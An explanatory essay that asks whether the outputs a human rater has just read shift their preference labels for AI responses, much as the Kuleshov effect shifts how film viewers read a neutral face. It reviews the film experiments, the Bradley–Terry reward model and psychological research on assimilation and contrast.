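# The Kuleshov effect and human preference data: does what a rater has just seen change the judgment of a model response?

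## The film experiment, preference labels and the question that joins them

The Kuleshov effect is the tendency of film viewers to attribute to a neutral face an emotion that fits the shot placed before or around it. It is named after Lev Kuleshov (1899–1970), a Soviet director and teacher who believed that cinema gets its power more from how shots are joined than from what they show. Preference data consists of records of which of two AI responses a person judged better, and developers use it to train chatbots and other assistants. The people who make these judgments, called raters or annotators, often work through a long queue, so they judge most responses just after reading other model outputs. Those outputs might change what a rater sees in a response, much as a shot of a plate of soup supposedly changed the emotion viewers saw in an actor's face. No published experiment appears to have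 applied Kuleshov's design to raters. The film research therefore provides a hypothesis and a way to test it, but direct evidence about raters has to come from other sources.

### Mozzhukhin's face

The best-known account of the experiment is a talk that Kuleshov's collaborator Vsevolod Pudovkin gave to the Film Society in London in February 1929, reprinted in his *Film Technique and Film Acting* (1954). The two men took quiet, static close-ups of Ivan Mozzhukhin, a star of pre-revolutionary Russian cinema, from an existing film, choosing ones that showed no feeling. They joined the face to three other shots, showing a plate of soup on a table, a dead woman in a coffin, and a little girl playing with a toy bear. The audience, who did not know the trick, "raved about the acting". They saw him looking pensively at the forgotten soup, grieving deeply over the woman and smiling lightly at the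 child. Pudovkin insists that the face was the same each time, but he also mentions "several close-ups" that were "all similar", so the shots may not have been identical.

Kuleshov's account in his own memoir is much shorter than Pudovkin's. Bordwell (2008) sets the two side by side in *What happens between shots happens between your ears*. Kuleshov lists a plate of soup, a girl and a child's coffin, and reports only that the shots "acquired a different meaning". He doesn't mention an audience praising anyone in the passage.

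In *Art of the Cinema*, Kuleshov also describes a test that grew out of an argument with a famous actor over whether editing can alter a performance. Kuleshov asked the actor to imagine a starving prisoner who gets a bowl of soup, and then a well-fed prisoner who longs for freedom and walks out into the sunlight. The actor answered, with some disdain, that the two reactions would obviously look different. Kuleshov filmed both and swapped the shots, and by his account nobody could see any difference in the face, though the two performances had nothing in common. The editing hid a real difference in this test, whereas in Pudovkin's story it made one blank face seem to show three emotions.

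The same book describes a smaller case in which Kuleshov was the viewer. In a 1920s film, the Red Army has just taken a village, and a frightened priest there turns over his portrait of the tsar to show Lenin on the back. Kuleshov knew that Lenin's portrait was unsmiling, but he still saw it smile several times. He then got hold of the prop and saw that the face was serious.

The Mozzhukhin footage has not survived, so nobody can settle which version is right. The date is also uncertain. Russell (2005), in *The Kuleshov Effect and the Death of the Auteur*, puts the experiment at about 1918 and adds that its conditions are unclear, while Bordwell puts the series at around 1921. Retellings also differ in the images they describe. A book description from UC Press has a sunny landscape in place of the girl, other versions have a woman on a divan, and Alfred Hitchcock, in an interview quoted in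 Fandor's *The Edit*, has a dead baby. None of the early accounts gives the number of viewers, the questions they were asked, or how they judged the face on its own. The early accounts therefore describe a demonstration by people who already believed in editing. Later researchers have repeated it under proper conditions, with mixed results.

The accounts also differ in the order of the shots, which matters more than the difference in props. In Pudovkin's account the soup and the girl come after the face, so viewers must have revised or completed their reading of a face they had already seen. Hitchcock's version cuts back to the face after showing the baby, so viewers also see the baby before the face. A rater who reads a response after some other output is closer to the position of Hitchcock's viewers than to that of Pudovkin's.

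### How a preference label trains a model

Training an assistant by trial and error requires a reward, a number that goes up when the assistant does well. Nobody knows how to write a formula for that number for a task such as giving tactful advice, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's reactions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form of RLHF to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards.

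For a language model, the process works roughly as follows. A developer takes a prompt, say a request for help with a difficult letter, and has a model write two responses. A rater reads both and marks the better one, and this mark is called a preference label. With more than two responses, the rater can rank them, and a ranking of four gives six pairwise comparisons. After collecting many labels, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score any response so that preferred ones tend to score higher. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

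A rule called the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the choices. Write *r*(*x*, *A*) for the score of response *A* to prompt *x*. The probability that a rater prefers *A* to *B* is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose *A* scores 1.4 and *B* scores 1.0. The difference is 0.4, *e* to the power −0.4 is about 0.67, and 1 divided by 1.67 is about 0.60. The model therefore predicts that a rater will choose *A* about 60% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 11.4 and 11.0 would also give about 60%.

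Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the current difference is 0.4 and a rater chooses *A*, the label moves the scores apart in proportion to 0.40 (one minus the predicted 0.60). If the rater chooses *B*, the label moves them together in proportion to 0.60, a larger adjustment because *B* was the less likely choice. The adjustments balance when raters choose *A* six times in ten. This method is still in use. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on judging which of two websites people prefer, trains its reward model with what it calls a standard Bradley–Terry loss.

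In this formula, *r* depends only on the prompt and the response, not on what the rater read a minute earlier. The model therefore predicts the same odds of choosing *A* over *B* whether the rater has just read a brilliant essay or gibberish. A Kuleshov effect would violate this assumption.

There is good reason to doubt that raters are so consistent. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of model responses, for near-identical items that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater had no real opinion about a greeting, which is plausible. But their analysis does not trace what came before each rating,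 so the variation could also be due to noise, boredom or the neighbouring items. They also note that most widely used preference datasets could not reveal such variation, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

Developers now take reward from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and from model judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, as well as from human choices. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a training set-up in which a model judge supplies the reward and stronger models grade the results, so that no person has to annotate every response. But the case for trusting those stronger models is partly that they agree with people as often as people agree with one another. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) also makes agreement with human judgments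 a central requirement for a model judge. A distortion in human labels can therefore affect a system that no rater worked on directly, because model judges are checked against those labels. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy target rather than the truth.

People also still do the rating. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026), Barry Schwartz relays a report by the news site 404 Media and compares OpenAI's human trainers with the thousands of raters Google uses for search. Ghafouri and colleagues say human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Each item may have only a few raters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which turns human annotations about privacy into a training reward, had an average of 2.47 annotators per training prompt, so there were few other judgments to offset one person's odd reading.

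### From the face to the response

In this analogy, the target response, whose wording stays fixed, corresponds to Mozzhukhin's face. The output the rater saw just before it corresponds to the soup or the coffin, and the rater corresponds to the audience. Just as viewers attributed hunger or grief to the face, the rater attributes to the response a level of quality or an intent, such as being careful or dodging the question.

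Ghafouri and colleagues give an example of what a blank face might look like in text. Someone asked a model whether Kanye is a good role model, and one rater scored its neutral reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. As Ghafouri and colleagues remark, a reader can take such an answer as balanced or as evasive, and the score probably depends on which reading the rater has in mind. The reply could easily look balanced to a rater who had just read a wild rant about a celebrity, and evasive to one who had just read three mealy-mouthed refusals. This would need to be tested, and there are serious reasons why it might not happen.

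A response usually has far more content than a blank face. If it gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol, the figure is wrong whatever output the rater saw before it. Film scholars have raised a similar objection to Kuleshov. Oxford University Press' *The Kuleshov Fallacy* discusses the scene in *Psycho* in which Marion Crane drives through the night with stolen money. Bernard Herrmann's score is harsh and edgy throughout, yet a faint smile is plainly visible on Janet Leigh's face when Marion imagines her boss discovering the theft. Kuleshov and Pudovkin had to search for shots with no expression, and the matching prediction is that context would shift raters' judgments most for bland, hedged or ambiguous responses and hardly at all for checkable ones. Kuleshov's prison test points the other way, since the editing supposedly overrode real acting, but it comes with no numbers and is hard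 to give much weight.

The tasks also differ. Mozzhukhin's audience had come to watch a film, and nobody had asked them to assess a face against written criteria. A rater usually has instructions, a rival response on the same screen and some reason to be careful. Care could weaken the effect, or reverse it if a rater who has just seen something excellent marks the next response down by comparison. Psychologists call a shift in judgment away from the earlier item contrast, and a shift towards it assimilation. The film effect is not quite either of these, because viewers saw Mozzhukhin's face as reacting to the soup, not as resembling it. A response in a queue is not ordinarily a reaction to the output before it, so the nearest equivalent may be an inference about a common author. For example, a rater who has found a model evasive so far may conclude that its next hedge is probably more evasion.

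That inference requires the rater to see the outputs as belonging together, and the analogy seems weakest here, judging by film scholars' own evidence. Bordwell lists what makes separate shots feel like one scene: a consistent background, matching light, no apparent gap in time and, above all, somebody looking. Ildirar and Ewing (2018), in *Revisiting the Kuleshov Effect with First-Time Viewers*, treat this continuity as a precondition of the emotional effect. People in rural Turkey who had never watched film or television saw the shots as unrelated pictures and did not show the effect. A rater's queue may jump from a tax question to a poem to a piece of code, with no story connecting them. Successive turns of one conversation are connected, so the analogy may fit them better.

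### Reading, label and model

The title question combines three questions: whether the preceding output changes how a rater reads the target response, whether it changes the label the rater records, and whether it changes the model a developer trains on those labels. A yes to one does not settle the next.

A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula shows how they come apart. Let *c* be whatever lift, positive or negative, the preceding output gives to a response in the rater's eyes. The choice then depends on

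$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) + c_A - c_B$$

If a series of rude outputs makes both *A* and *B* look kinder by 0.4, the rater's judgment of each response changes, but the shifts cancel and the odds of preferring *A* to *B* stay the same. If only *A* gains 0.4, a tied pair becomes 60–40 in *A*'s favor, and some labels change. The 0.4 is only illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured *c* for raters of model responses.

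Changed labels need not bias the trained model in any particular direction. When the order of tasks is random, context will raise the ratings of the same kind of response on some occasions and lower them on others. Over many labels, most of this behaves like noise, which makes the scores less precise without favouring one style. Bias can arise when context and content are correlated. If blunt answers happened to follow rambling ones more often than other answers did, and were rated higher as a result, the reward model could fit the gain only by scoring bluntness higher. The assistant would then learn to be blunt even in conversations where nothing rambling had come before.

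Each question also needs its own test. To study the reading, researchers have to ask raters what they took a response to mean or intend. To study the label, they only need to compare choices on identical pairs shown after different outputs. To study the effect on the model, they have to train a model on each set of labels and compare the results. The film experiments are relevant only to the reading.

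## What the Kuleshov experiments have found

Since 1992, film scholars and psychologists have tested Kuleshov's demonstration in at least ten controlled experiments. In most of them, people judged a neutral face differently depending on what they saw beside it. The difference ranged from about a third of the rating scale to about a fiftieth, and the smallest shift came from the experiment whose procedure is most like a rater's queue.

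### Faces edited into a film

The best-known attempt to repeat the demonstration failed. In 1992 the film scholars Prince and Hensley cut from an actor's face to a bowl of soup, a child playing or a woman in a coffin, then back to the face. They showed the sequences to 137 students, who each judged one sequence and ticked an emotion on a list that included "no emotion". Most ticked "no emotion". A press summary, io9's *Can the Kuleshov Effect really control your perception of other people’s feelings?*, says that 88% of people called the face neutral when they saw it alone, 68% with the soup and 61% with the child or the coffin. If those figures are right, the extra shots did make the face look less blank. But *How Context Influences Our Perception of Emotional Faces* (Calbi, Heimann and colleagues, 2017) reports that the students who saw an emotion did not see the one that fitted the shot.

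Collecting one judgment per person makes for a weak test, because people differ a lot in how they read any face. When each group sees a different sequence, those differences are hard to separate from the effect of the context. Baranowski and Hecht (2017) make roughly this criticism in *The Auditory Kuleshov Effect*, and Bruni (2015), in *Re-Examining the Kuleshov Effect*, adds that Prince and Hensley reported no statistical analysis. Later researchers mostly showed every participant every kind of context, and they mostly found an effect.

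In *Does the Kuleshov Effect Really Exist?*, Barratt, Rédei and colleagues (2016) showed 36 people 24 sequences each. The sequences included scenes of happiness, sadness, hunger, fear or desire, and there was a control condition. For each emotion, viewers chose the matching label more often than any other. Their ratings of how positive and how excited the face seemed also shifted in the expected directions, although Baranowski and Hecht point out that the shifts were reliable only for the sadness and desire scenes.

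Calbi and colleagues tested 28 viewers with 18 six-second sequences, in which the face was turned to one side so that the person seemed to be looking at the scene. The frightening scenes included snakes, a growling dog and war, and the happy scenes included puppies and newborn babies. On a scale from −4 to +4, viewers rated a face 1.25 points lower with a frightening scene than with a dull view of a city or the countryside. Happy scenes raised the rating by about half a point, too little to be reliable with so few people. In a 2019 follow-up that also recorded brain waves, the same group found a reliable rise for happy scenes.

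Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reexamining the Kuleshov effect*, describe that follow-up and report two experiments of their own, made with a professional director. They filmed actors against a blue screen, then added the surroundings of the scene each actor was supposedly watching. On a scale from −1 to 1, 59 viewers rated the neutral faces −0.45 on average with frightening scenes, 0.07 with neutral scenes and 0.27 with happy ones. Another 31 people did the task in a brain scanner, with gaps of four to six seconds between the shots, and the shift was nearly as large relative to the scale.

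These numbers may be too high. Cao and colleagues showed all ten scenes of one kind together, so a mood could build up over ten frightening scenes, or viewers could spot the pattern. The instructions for the first experiment also defined the ends of the scale as fearful and happy, the same emotions as in the scenes. Each face appeared with only one scene, so the three conditions used different actors, though a separate group had rated the three sets of faces as equally neutral.

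Music can also serve as the context. Baranowski and Hecht had 30 students watch actors who were watching something dull, such as a man walking down a hallway, with happy music, sad music or none. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the actors' happiness at an average of 1.74 with happy music and 1.19 with sad music. The actor's expression mattered more, since smiling faces scored 2.35 and neutral ones 0.96. The music had its clearest effect on the neutral faces, as one would expect if context matters most when the face shows little emotion.

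Still, a preceding clip can change how people judge a face that already shows an emotion. In 1988 the psychologist Wallbott showed people emotional clips from films and television dramas, followed by faces expressing various emotions. The clips significantly changed the emotions that people attributed to the actors, according to Mullennix, Barber and Cory (2019) in *An examination of the Kuleshov effect using still photographs*.

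### Valence and emotion category

These experiments measure valence and emotion category, which are easy to confuse. Valence is how positive or negative the face seems, and viewers usually rate it on a scale. The emotion category is the kind of emotion, such as fear, sadness or disgust, and viewers usually choose a word for it. Fear and sadness are both negative, so two viewers could give a face the same valence and still disagree about what the person feels.

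In Pudovkin's story, the audience saw a different category of expression in each sequence, such as grief in one and a light smile in another. A shift in valence alone would be a much smaller effect. The face would seem a little less pleasant after a picture of a coffin, but nobody would see grief. The same distinction applies to text. A rater who has just read something hostile might give the next reply 60 points instead of 65 but still describe it in the same words. Or the rater might interpret what the reply is doing differently, and call it evasive where they would otherwise have called it careful.

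Results for categories depend heavily on which labels viewers can choose. Calbi and colleagues offered six emotions and "other", but no "neutral", so viewers who saw a blank face had no obvious label for it. After frightening scenes, 24.4% of the answers were "fear", and after happy scenes, 35.7% were "happiness". Calbi and colleagues compare these figures with the 14.3% expected from random choice among seven options. The neutral scenes are a better comparison because viewers chose some labels more often than others even after those scenes, calling 11.3% of the faces fearful and 20.2% happy. Compared with the neutral scenes, the increase was 13.1 percentage points for fear and 15.5 for happiness.

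A list of words also helps people recognize emotions they might not have named themselves. Bruni cites a 1971 study by Izard in which people named facial expressions correctly 57.7% of the time in their own words and 83.4% of the time when they chose from a list. In Bruni's own experiment, 150 students rated how strongly an actor showed each of eight emotions, and the Kuleshov effect appeared for only some of the emotions.

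The effect was also inconsistent in free descriptions. Ildirar and Ewing, whose first-time viewers saw no connection between the shots, also tested 20 people from the same region who had watched television before. All 20 placed the man and the object in the same scene, and 55% said that the man looked sad when he appeared with the gravestone. But when he appeared with the soup, nobody called him hungry, and viewers thought he was waiting for someone or deciding whether to eat. Nobody clearly saw happiness in his face when he appeared with the little girl.

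### Unconnected pictures and faces

In most of these experiments, viewers could easily believe that the person was looking at the scene. A rater usually has no such reason to connect one output with the next, so the two experiments that remove the connection between person and scene are more relevant.

Mullennix and colleagues showed 44 students a photograph, asked how much they liked it, and then showed them a neutral face looking straight at the camera. The researchers never mentioned a connection between the two, and an average of about ten seconds passed between the start of the liking question and the choice of an emotion for the face. Students still called the face sad more often after an unpleasant photograph (20% of trials) than after a neutral one (14%), and happy less often (6% compared with 10%). Unpleasant photographs lowered the face's valence rating by about half a point on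 a nine-point scale, but pleasant ones did not raise it.

Szaszkó and Loebus (2026), in *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization*, ran a similar but much longer experiment with 32 psychology students in Vienna. On each trial, the student looked at a photograph for at least two seconds and rated it from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). The photographs came from a standard set with known ratings and ranged from dogs and beaches to crying babies and surgery. The student then watched a looping two-second video of an actor looking into the camera with a neutral face, rated the face on the same scale, and said whether it was happy, sad, neutral, fearful or disgusted. Each student completed 486 trials in random order and saw each of the 18 faces 27 times, nine each after positive, neutral and negative photographs.

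The photographs worked as intended, with average ratings of 5.74 for positive ones, 4.51 for neutral ones and 2.96 for negative ones. The faces that followed them averaged 3.98, 3.93 and 3.87, respectively. The gap between positive and negative was therefore 2.78 points for the photographs and 0.11 points for the faces, about 4% as large. Szaszkó and Loebus could detect such a small difference because they had nearly 14,000 ratings, even after dropping two faces that didn't look neutral enough. Adding the type of photograph to their statistical model explained a further 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

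Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual scores are spread. Compared with neutral photographs, *d* was 0.05 for positive photographs and −0.08 for negative ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.08 means that a face after a negative photograph would get a lower rating than a face after a neutral photograph about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

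The photographs had no reliable effect on which emotion students named, and the estimated change in the use of any label was below one percentage point. Szaszkó and Loebus suggest that people may quickly register whether a face is pleasant but need stronger cues to name an emotion. They also suggest that people may instead need to see the face as reacting to something, which this design discouraged.

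Labels may also simply be a less sensitive measure than ratings. A rating scale can register a slight shift, but a label changes only if the shift is large enough to make someone choose a different word, and an average shift of a tenth of a point would do that for very few people. The lack of an effect on labels is therefore not good evidence that valence and category work differently.

What the students thought they were rating also matters. Szaszkó and Loebus told them that valence meant the emotional impression that the photo or face evoked. A faint bad mood from a picture of surgery could lower that rating without changing what the students thought the actor was feeling. Mullennix and colleagues instead asked how positive or negative the person in the photograph felt.

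The Vienna experiment is more informative about raters than the ones with better films, because its students rated one item and then the next, as raters do when they work through a queue. The students had to pay attention to the first item to judge it, they used the same scale for both, and no story joined the two. The match is far from perfect, because a photograph of a beach and a stranger's face are different kinds of thing, whereas a rater goes from one model response to another and could easily compare them.

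### Why the results differ

The valence shifts are easier to compare as a share of each scale. The table shows the average rating of faces with positive contexts minus the average with negative contexts, with the difference divided by the length of the scale.

| Experiment | Link between context and face | Shift | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, on a laptop | Film scene with matching backgrounds | 0.72 of 2 points | 36% |
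| Cao and colleagues, in a scanner | The same scenes, with gaps between shots | 2.37 of 8 points | 30% |
| Calbi and colleagues | Face seems to look at the scene | 1.77 of 8 points | 22% |
| Mullennix and colleagues | Separate photographs, context rated first | 0.40 of 8 points | 5% |
| Szaszkó and Loebus | Separate photograph and video, context rated first | 0.11 of 6 points | 2% |

The shift shrinks as the connection between the context and the face gets weaker, which fits the view that the effect depends on continuity between the shots. Baranowski and Hecht list the film theorist Per Persson's eight proposed conditions that help viewers conclude that a person is looking at an object. For example, the person should not look into the camera, the surroundings should match, the sound should carry on across the cut, and the face should appear both before and after the object. Cao and colleagues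 took great care to match the surroundings, but Szaszkó and Loebus had their actors face the camera so that nobody would think the actors were looking at the photograph.

Gaze direction seems to matter most for first-time viewers. Those in Ildirar and Ewing's study did not connect a man looking into the camera with the soup that followed. So the researchers made a new clip during the fieldwork, in which an old woman looked down and the soup appeared on a low table of the kind these viewers ate from. Everyone who saw it said she was sitting at the table and waiting. The experienced viewers connected every sequence, even though the men in them looked straight into the camera.

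The pattern in the table can't be attributed to continuity alone, because the experiments differ in other ways too. The large shifts came from moving images, some of them of murder or war, and the small ones from still photographs. The Vienna students saw each face 27 times, which may have dulled their reactions. In both experiments with small shifts, people rated the context before they rated the face. Szaszkó and Loebus thought this would strengthen the effect by ensuring that people took in the photograph. It could just as well weaken the effect, because someone who has just recorded that a photograph is unpleasant may be less likely to attribute the unpleasantness to the next thing they see. Neither team ran a version without the first rating, so we don't know which happened.

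The two experiments with unconnected pictures also got different results for labels. Continuity can't explain the difference, since neither experiment had any, but the instructions might. Mullennix and colleagues told their students that the people in the photographs were looking at things that provoked emotional reactions. Students expecting a reaction would probably look for one, and these students called the faces neutral only 39% of the time. In Vienna, where the instructions gave no such hint, students chose "neutral" in 71% of trials after neutral photographs. In an earlier pilot test of the faces Mullennix and colleagues used, about 86% of answers were "neutral", but the participants saw those faces mixed in with openly emotional ones, which would have made the neutral faces look blanker.

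Faces that researchers call neutral may look slightly negative to viewers. In *Cryptic Emotions and the Emergence of a Metatheory of Mind* (2018), Cutting and Armstrong asked 21 students to rate supposedly neutral faces on a seven-point scale, and the average was 3.31, below the midpoint of 4. If many such faces already look negative, a grim scene would reinforce that impression, while a cheerful one would have to counteract it. This may partly explain why negative contexts moved the ratings further than positive ones in all five experiments in the table. Calbi and colleagues offer another explanation, that signs of danger attract more attention than pleasant scenes do.

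It is less clear whether viewers' knowledge of the Kuleshov effect matters. Szaszkó and Loebus list such knowledge as a weakness of the early experiment that found nothing, apparently Prince and Hensley's. io9 instead reports the problem in a different experiment, in which French students named the effect on their answer sheets. Seven of Cao and colleagues' 59 laptop viewers had heard of the effect and rated the faces no differently from the rest, though seven people are too few to show much. The 31 people in the scanner are more useful evidence, because none of them knew of the effect and they still showed a large shift.

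### The sceptical reading

Cutting and Armstrong doubt that the Kuleshov effect is a general psychological effect. They argue that three brief shots are not enough, and that a film has to draw viewers into its story before they will infer a character's state of mind from a cut. They also studied Hollywood shots of characters reacting silently at the end of a conversation. Students rated stills of these faces as slightly negative and slightly aroused, so film-makers seem to prefer a face with a hint of suppressed feeling to the blank one in Kuleshov's demonstration.

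The results from Cao and colleagues, published six years later, are a fairly good reply to the first point, because the shifts were large even though the sequences lasted eight seconds and had no larger story around them. But a sceptic can answer that the viewers guessed what the researchers wanted. Anyone who sees a face, a murder and the face again, and then rates the face from fearful to happy, can work out which answer would make sense.

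Mullennix and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that people who were matching the label to the photograph would have done so every time. This argument is weak, because people might follow a hint only sometimes.

The Vienna experiment is harder to explain this way. Its instructions gave no hint of a connection, the order was random, and students who wanted to please the researchers would probably have changed their ratings by more than a tenth of a point. This isn't conclusive, though, because one or two very obliging students among the 32 could have shifted the average by that much.

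Brain imaging does not settle the question. In 2006 Mobbs and colleagues scanned 14 people as they watched four-second emotional clips, each followed four to eight seconds later by a neutral or faintly expressive face. People rated the faces as happier after positive clips and sadder after negative ones, and the clips also changed activity in brain regions that process emotion and social information. But, as Mullennix and colleagues point out, the researchers had told participants that each face was a response to the clip. One would also expect brain activity to differ if people were still upset by the clip or were thinking about which answer to give.

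Baranowski and Hecht set out the two accounts of how the effect works that underlie this dispute. In the first, which Calbi and colleagues favour, the scene makes viewers feel something and they project that feeling onto the face. In the second, viewers work out what a person in that situation would probably feel and read the face accordingly. The experiments so far do not distinguish between the two. The difference matters for raters because a leftover feeling could affect their judgment of the next item whatever it was, whereas an inference would require some reason to think the two items were related.

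### What to expect from raters

In a queue of unrelated items, the best available guess is that a rater's judgment shifts very slightly in valence towards the preceding output. In Vienna, ratings differed by only 0.11 points between faces that followed clearly pleasant photographs and faces that followed clearly unpleasant ones, and most model outputs are less upsetting than a picture of surgery. Scores would probably shift more readily than descriptions, and a bad output might have more influence than a good one.

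The direction of the effect is less certain than its size. Mullennix and colleagues found that faces looked slightly calmer after unpleasant photographs, which were also the most arousing, and suggest that contrast was the reason. Two model responses are much easier to compare than a photograph and a face, so contrast could cancel or outweigh a small shift toward what the rater has just seen.

A larger effect is plausible where outputs seem to belong together, such as when they come from one conversation or the rater believes one model wrote them all. The film experiments paired blank faces with scenes chosen for their emotional force, so their shifts of 22% to 36% are not an estimate of the effect's size here. But people do sometimes connect items that an experimenter meant to keep separate. Ildirar and Ewing showed the little girl straight after the gravestone, as a separate sequence with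 its own questions. A quarter of the experienced viewers connected the two sequences and said the man was trying to forget someone he had lost.

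## Which arrangements of outputs could change a rater's reading

In the film experiments, context influenced viewers most when they could see the face and the scene as parts of one situation. Raters see model outputs together in at least five arrangements, some of which give them much more reason than others to connect the outputs. The arrangements also differ in whether the reward model later receives what the rater saw. If it does, it can learn that a response is good in that setting; otherwise, it learns the setting's effect on the label as if it were part of the response's quality.

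### Five arrangements

Continuity is strongest across the earlier turns of one conversation, because the user and assistant stay the same and each turn answers the last. A rater who reads "Yes, that should be fine" has to look back to find out what should be fine. The reward model normally receives these turns too, because developers treat the whole conversation so far as the prompt, the *x* in the Bradley–Terry formula. But a developer may truncate long conversations before training, in which case the rater has seen turns that the reward model doesn't receive.

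The two responses in a pair are alternative answers to the same prompt. They may come from the same model, but neither is a reply to the other. The reward model scores each response separately, so if one looks generous to a rater only because the other was stingy, training will still raise its score.

Several responses shown on one screen have about as much continuity as a pair, but the preference data leaves out more of the context. Developers usually split a ranking into pairs, and training treats each pair as if the rater had seen only those two responses, even though the others may have shaped the rater's idea of a good answer.

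The previous task in the queue has the least continuity with the current one. It usually comes from a different user with a different question, and often from a different model. The reward model's input includes nothing from the previous task.

A regenerated answer is a second attempt at the same prompt, which a chat user typically requests because the first one disappointed. Continuity between the two answers is high, since the question and the assistant stay the same. The developer may store both answers as a comparison pair for the reward model. But if the developer stores the user's rating of the second answer with only the prompt, the reward model doesn't receive the first answer.

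### What decides between assimilation and contrast

Continuity helps to explain how strongly context influences a judgment, but not in which direction. Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, explain the direction with their inclusion/exclusion model. To evaluate something (the target), a person forms a mental picture of it and of a standard to compare it with, building both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily. The judgment moves towards context that becomes part of the picture of the target (assimilation) and away from context that becomes part of the standard (contrast).

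Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, illustrate this with an experiment on German politicians. People who had just thought about a politician involved in a scandal had less trust in politicians in general, but more trust in each specific politician they rated. They included the disgraced politician in their impression of the group because he belongs to it, but could only use him as a standard of comparison when judging other individuals.

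An evasive model output may similarly make the next one look straightforward by comparison, because the two are separate answers. But a rater who believes that one model wrote both may treat the evasiveness as typical of the model and carry that impression over to the next answer, as people apply a stereotype to a stranger. The same evasive output could therefore raise or lower the next judgment. Bless and Schwarz expect such stereotyping to be strongest when people know little else about the individual, which again suggests that bland responses are the most vulnerable.

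Superficial cues can make things seem to belong together. In one experiment that Bless and Schwarz describe, people judged a new Italian car called the Milano in line with the brand's image when the brand's other cars were also named after Italian cities. When the other cars had names like Circle and Triangle, they judged it in contrast to the brand. A rating screen that labels every output "Assistant" might have the same effect as the city names.

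According to Bless and Schwarz, whether people include context in their impression of the target depends on whether it came to mind for an irrelevant reason, whether it describes the target, and whether using it would fit the norms of conversation.

The evidence on irrelevant reasons comes largely from priming experiments, in which people read words for personality traits in one study and then form an impression of a person in a supposedly separate one. In a 1993 experiment by Strack and colleagues, people's impressions shifted towards the traits they had read, but shifted away from them if the researchers had just asked them to list the words. The usual explanation is that people who notice an unwanted influence try to correct for it and overcorrect. This evidence is the weakest part of the theory's support, because when many laboratories repeated a classic priming experiment in 2018, they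 found almost no effect.

The evidence on conversational norms comes from surveys. In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life. The two answers correlated at 0.32 when the question about life came first and at 0.67 when the question about marriage came first, because people then had their marriage in mind. But when the interviewer introduced the two questions together, the correlation fell to 0.18. People apparently took the question about life to mean the rest of their life, since they had already reported on their marriage. The same norm might affect how raters judge regenerated answers. A rater who has just read that a flight takes nine hours may give the second answer little credit for repeating it, even though the fact would count in that answer's favour if it stood alone.

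These effects weaken when people have other information to consider. The correlation of 0.67 fell to 0.43 when people answered questions about their job and leisure time, as well as their marriage, before the question about life. By the same logic, a rival response should affect a rater's judgment more in a pair, where it may be the only point of comparison, than on a screen with three rivals.

Whether raters see responses one at a time or together can also matter. Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman found in 1987 that a face looked more attractive when it followed less attractive faces, but less attractive when it appeared beside a less attractive face. If the same holds for responses, the difference between two of them would seem larger when raters see them in sequence and smaller when they see them side by side. For example, if *A* deserves a score 1.0 higher than *B*, raters should choose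 it 73% of the time. If showing the two together shrinks the apparent gap to 0.6, they will choose it about 65% of the time, and the reward model will learn too small a difference. But this may not carry over to preference labels, because a rater who has to pick a winner looks for differences, and Bless and Schwarz report that a search for differences produces contrast.

The Kuleshov effect is an assimilation of meaning. Viewers used the soup to decide what the face expressed, rather than as a standard to measure it against. Judging quality, however, requires a standard, and the last response a rater graded is a convenient one. In a 1953 experiment by Brown, people judged a weight to be lighter after judging a heavy one, but not after merely moving an equally heavy tray out of the way. A rater's previous item is part of the task and easy to compare with the next one, so contrast seems likely,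 at least in quality scores.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) considered both assimilation and contrast in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, but every annotator of a given batch of tweets saw them in the same order, so the data could not separate the two effects.

### A terse answer after a warm one and a hostile one

Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit, and the model replies, "Yes, if you left before the lease ended. Check clause 12." The reply is neither kind nor unkind, and it contains no explicit emotion words. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) examines why annotators disagree about the emotion in a line of dialogue, and finds that they have to rely on context when such words are missing.

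The rater reads a terse reply right after reading either a warm output, which sympathized with its user and offered to draft a letter, or a hostile one, which told its user to read things before signing them. The two accounts predict opposite readings of the terse reply.

| How the rater uses the preceding output | After the warm output | After the hostile output |
|---|---|---|
| As part of the target | Brisk, but on the tenant's side | Curt and faintly contemptuous |
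| As the standard | Cold | Perfectly civil |

The readings in the upper row seem more likely when the same assistant wrote both outputs in one conversation, because the rater then has good reason to treat them as one speaker's behaviour. The readings in the lower row seem more likely when the outputs answer different users in a queue.

A judgment can also move toward the earlier item on one attribute and away from it on another. In an example from Bless and Schwarz, a scandal involving one conservative politician may make another look more conservative and more trustworthy. Similarly, a rater who has just read the warm output might find the terse reply friendlier but less helpful than they otherwise would. If friendliness rises by 5 points, helpfulness falls by 5 and the rater weighs them equally, the overall score doesn't change, and neither does any preference label based on it.

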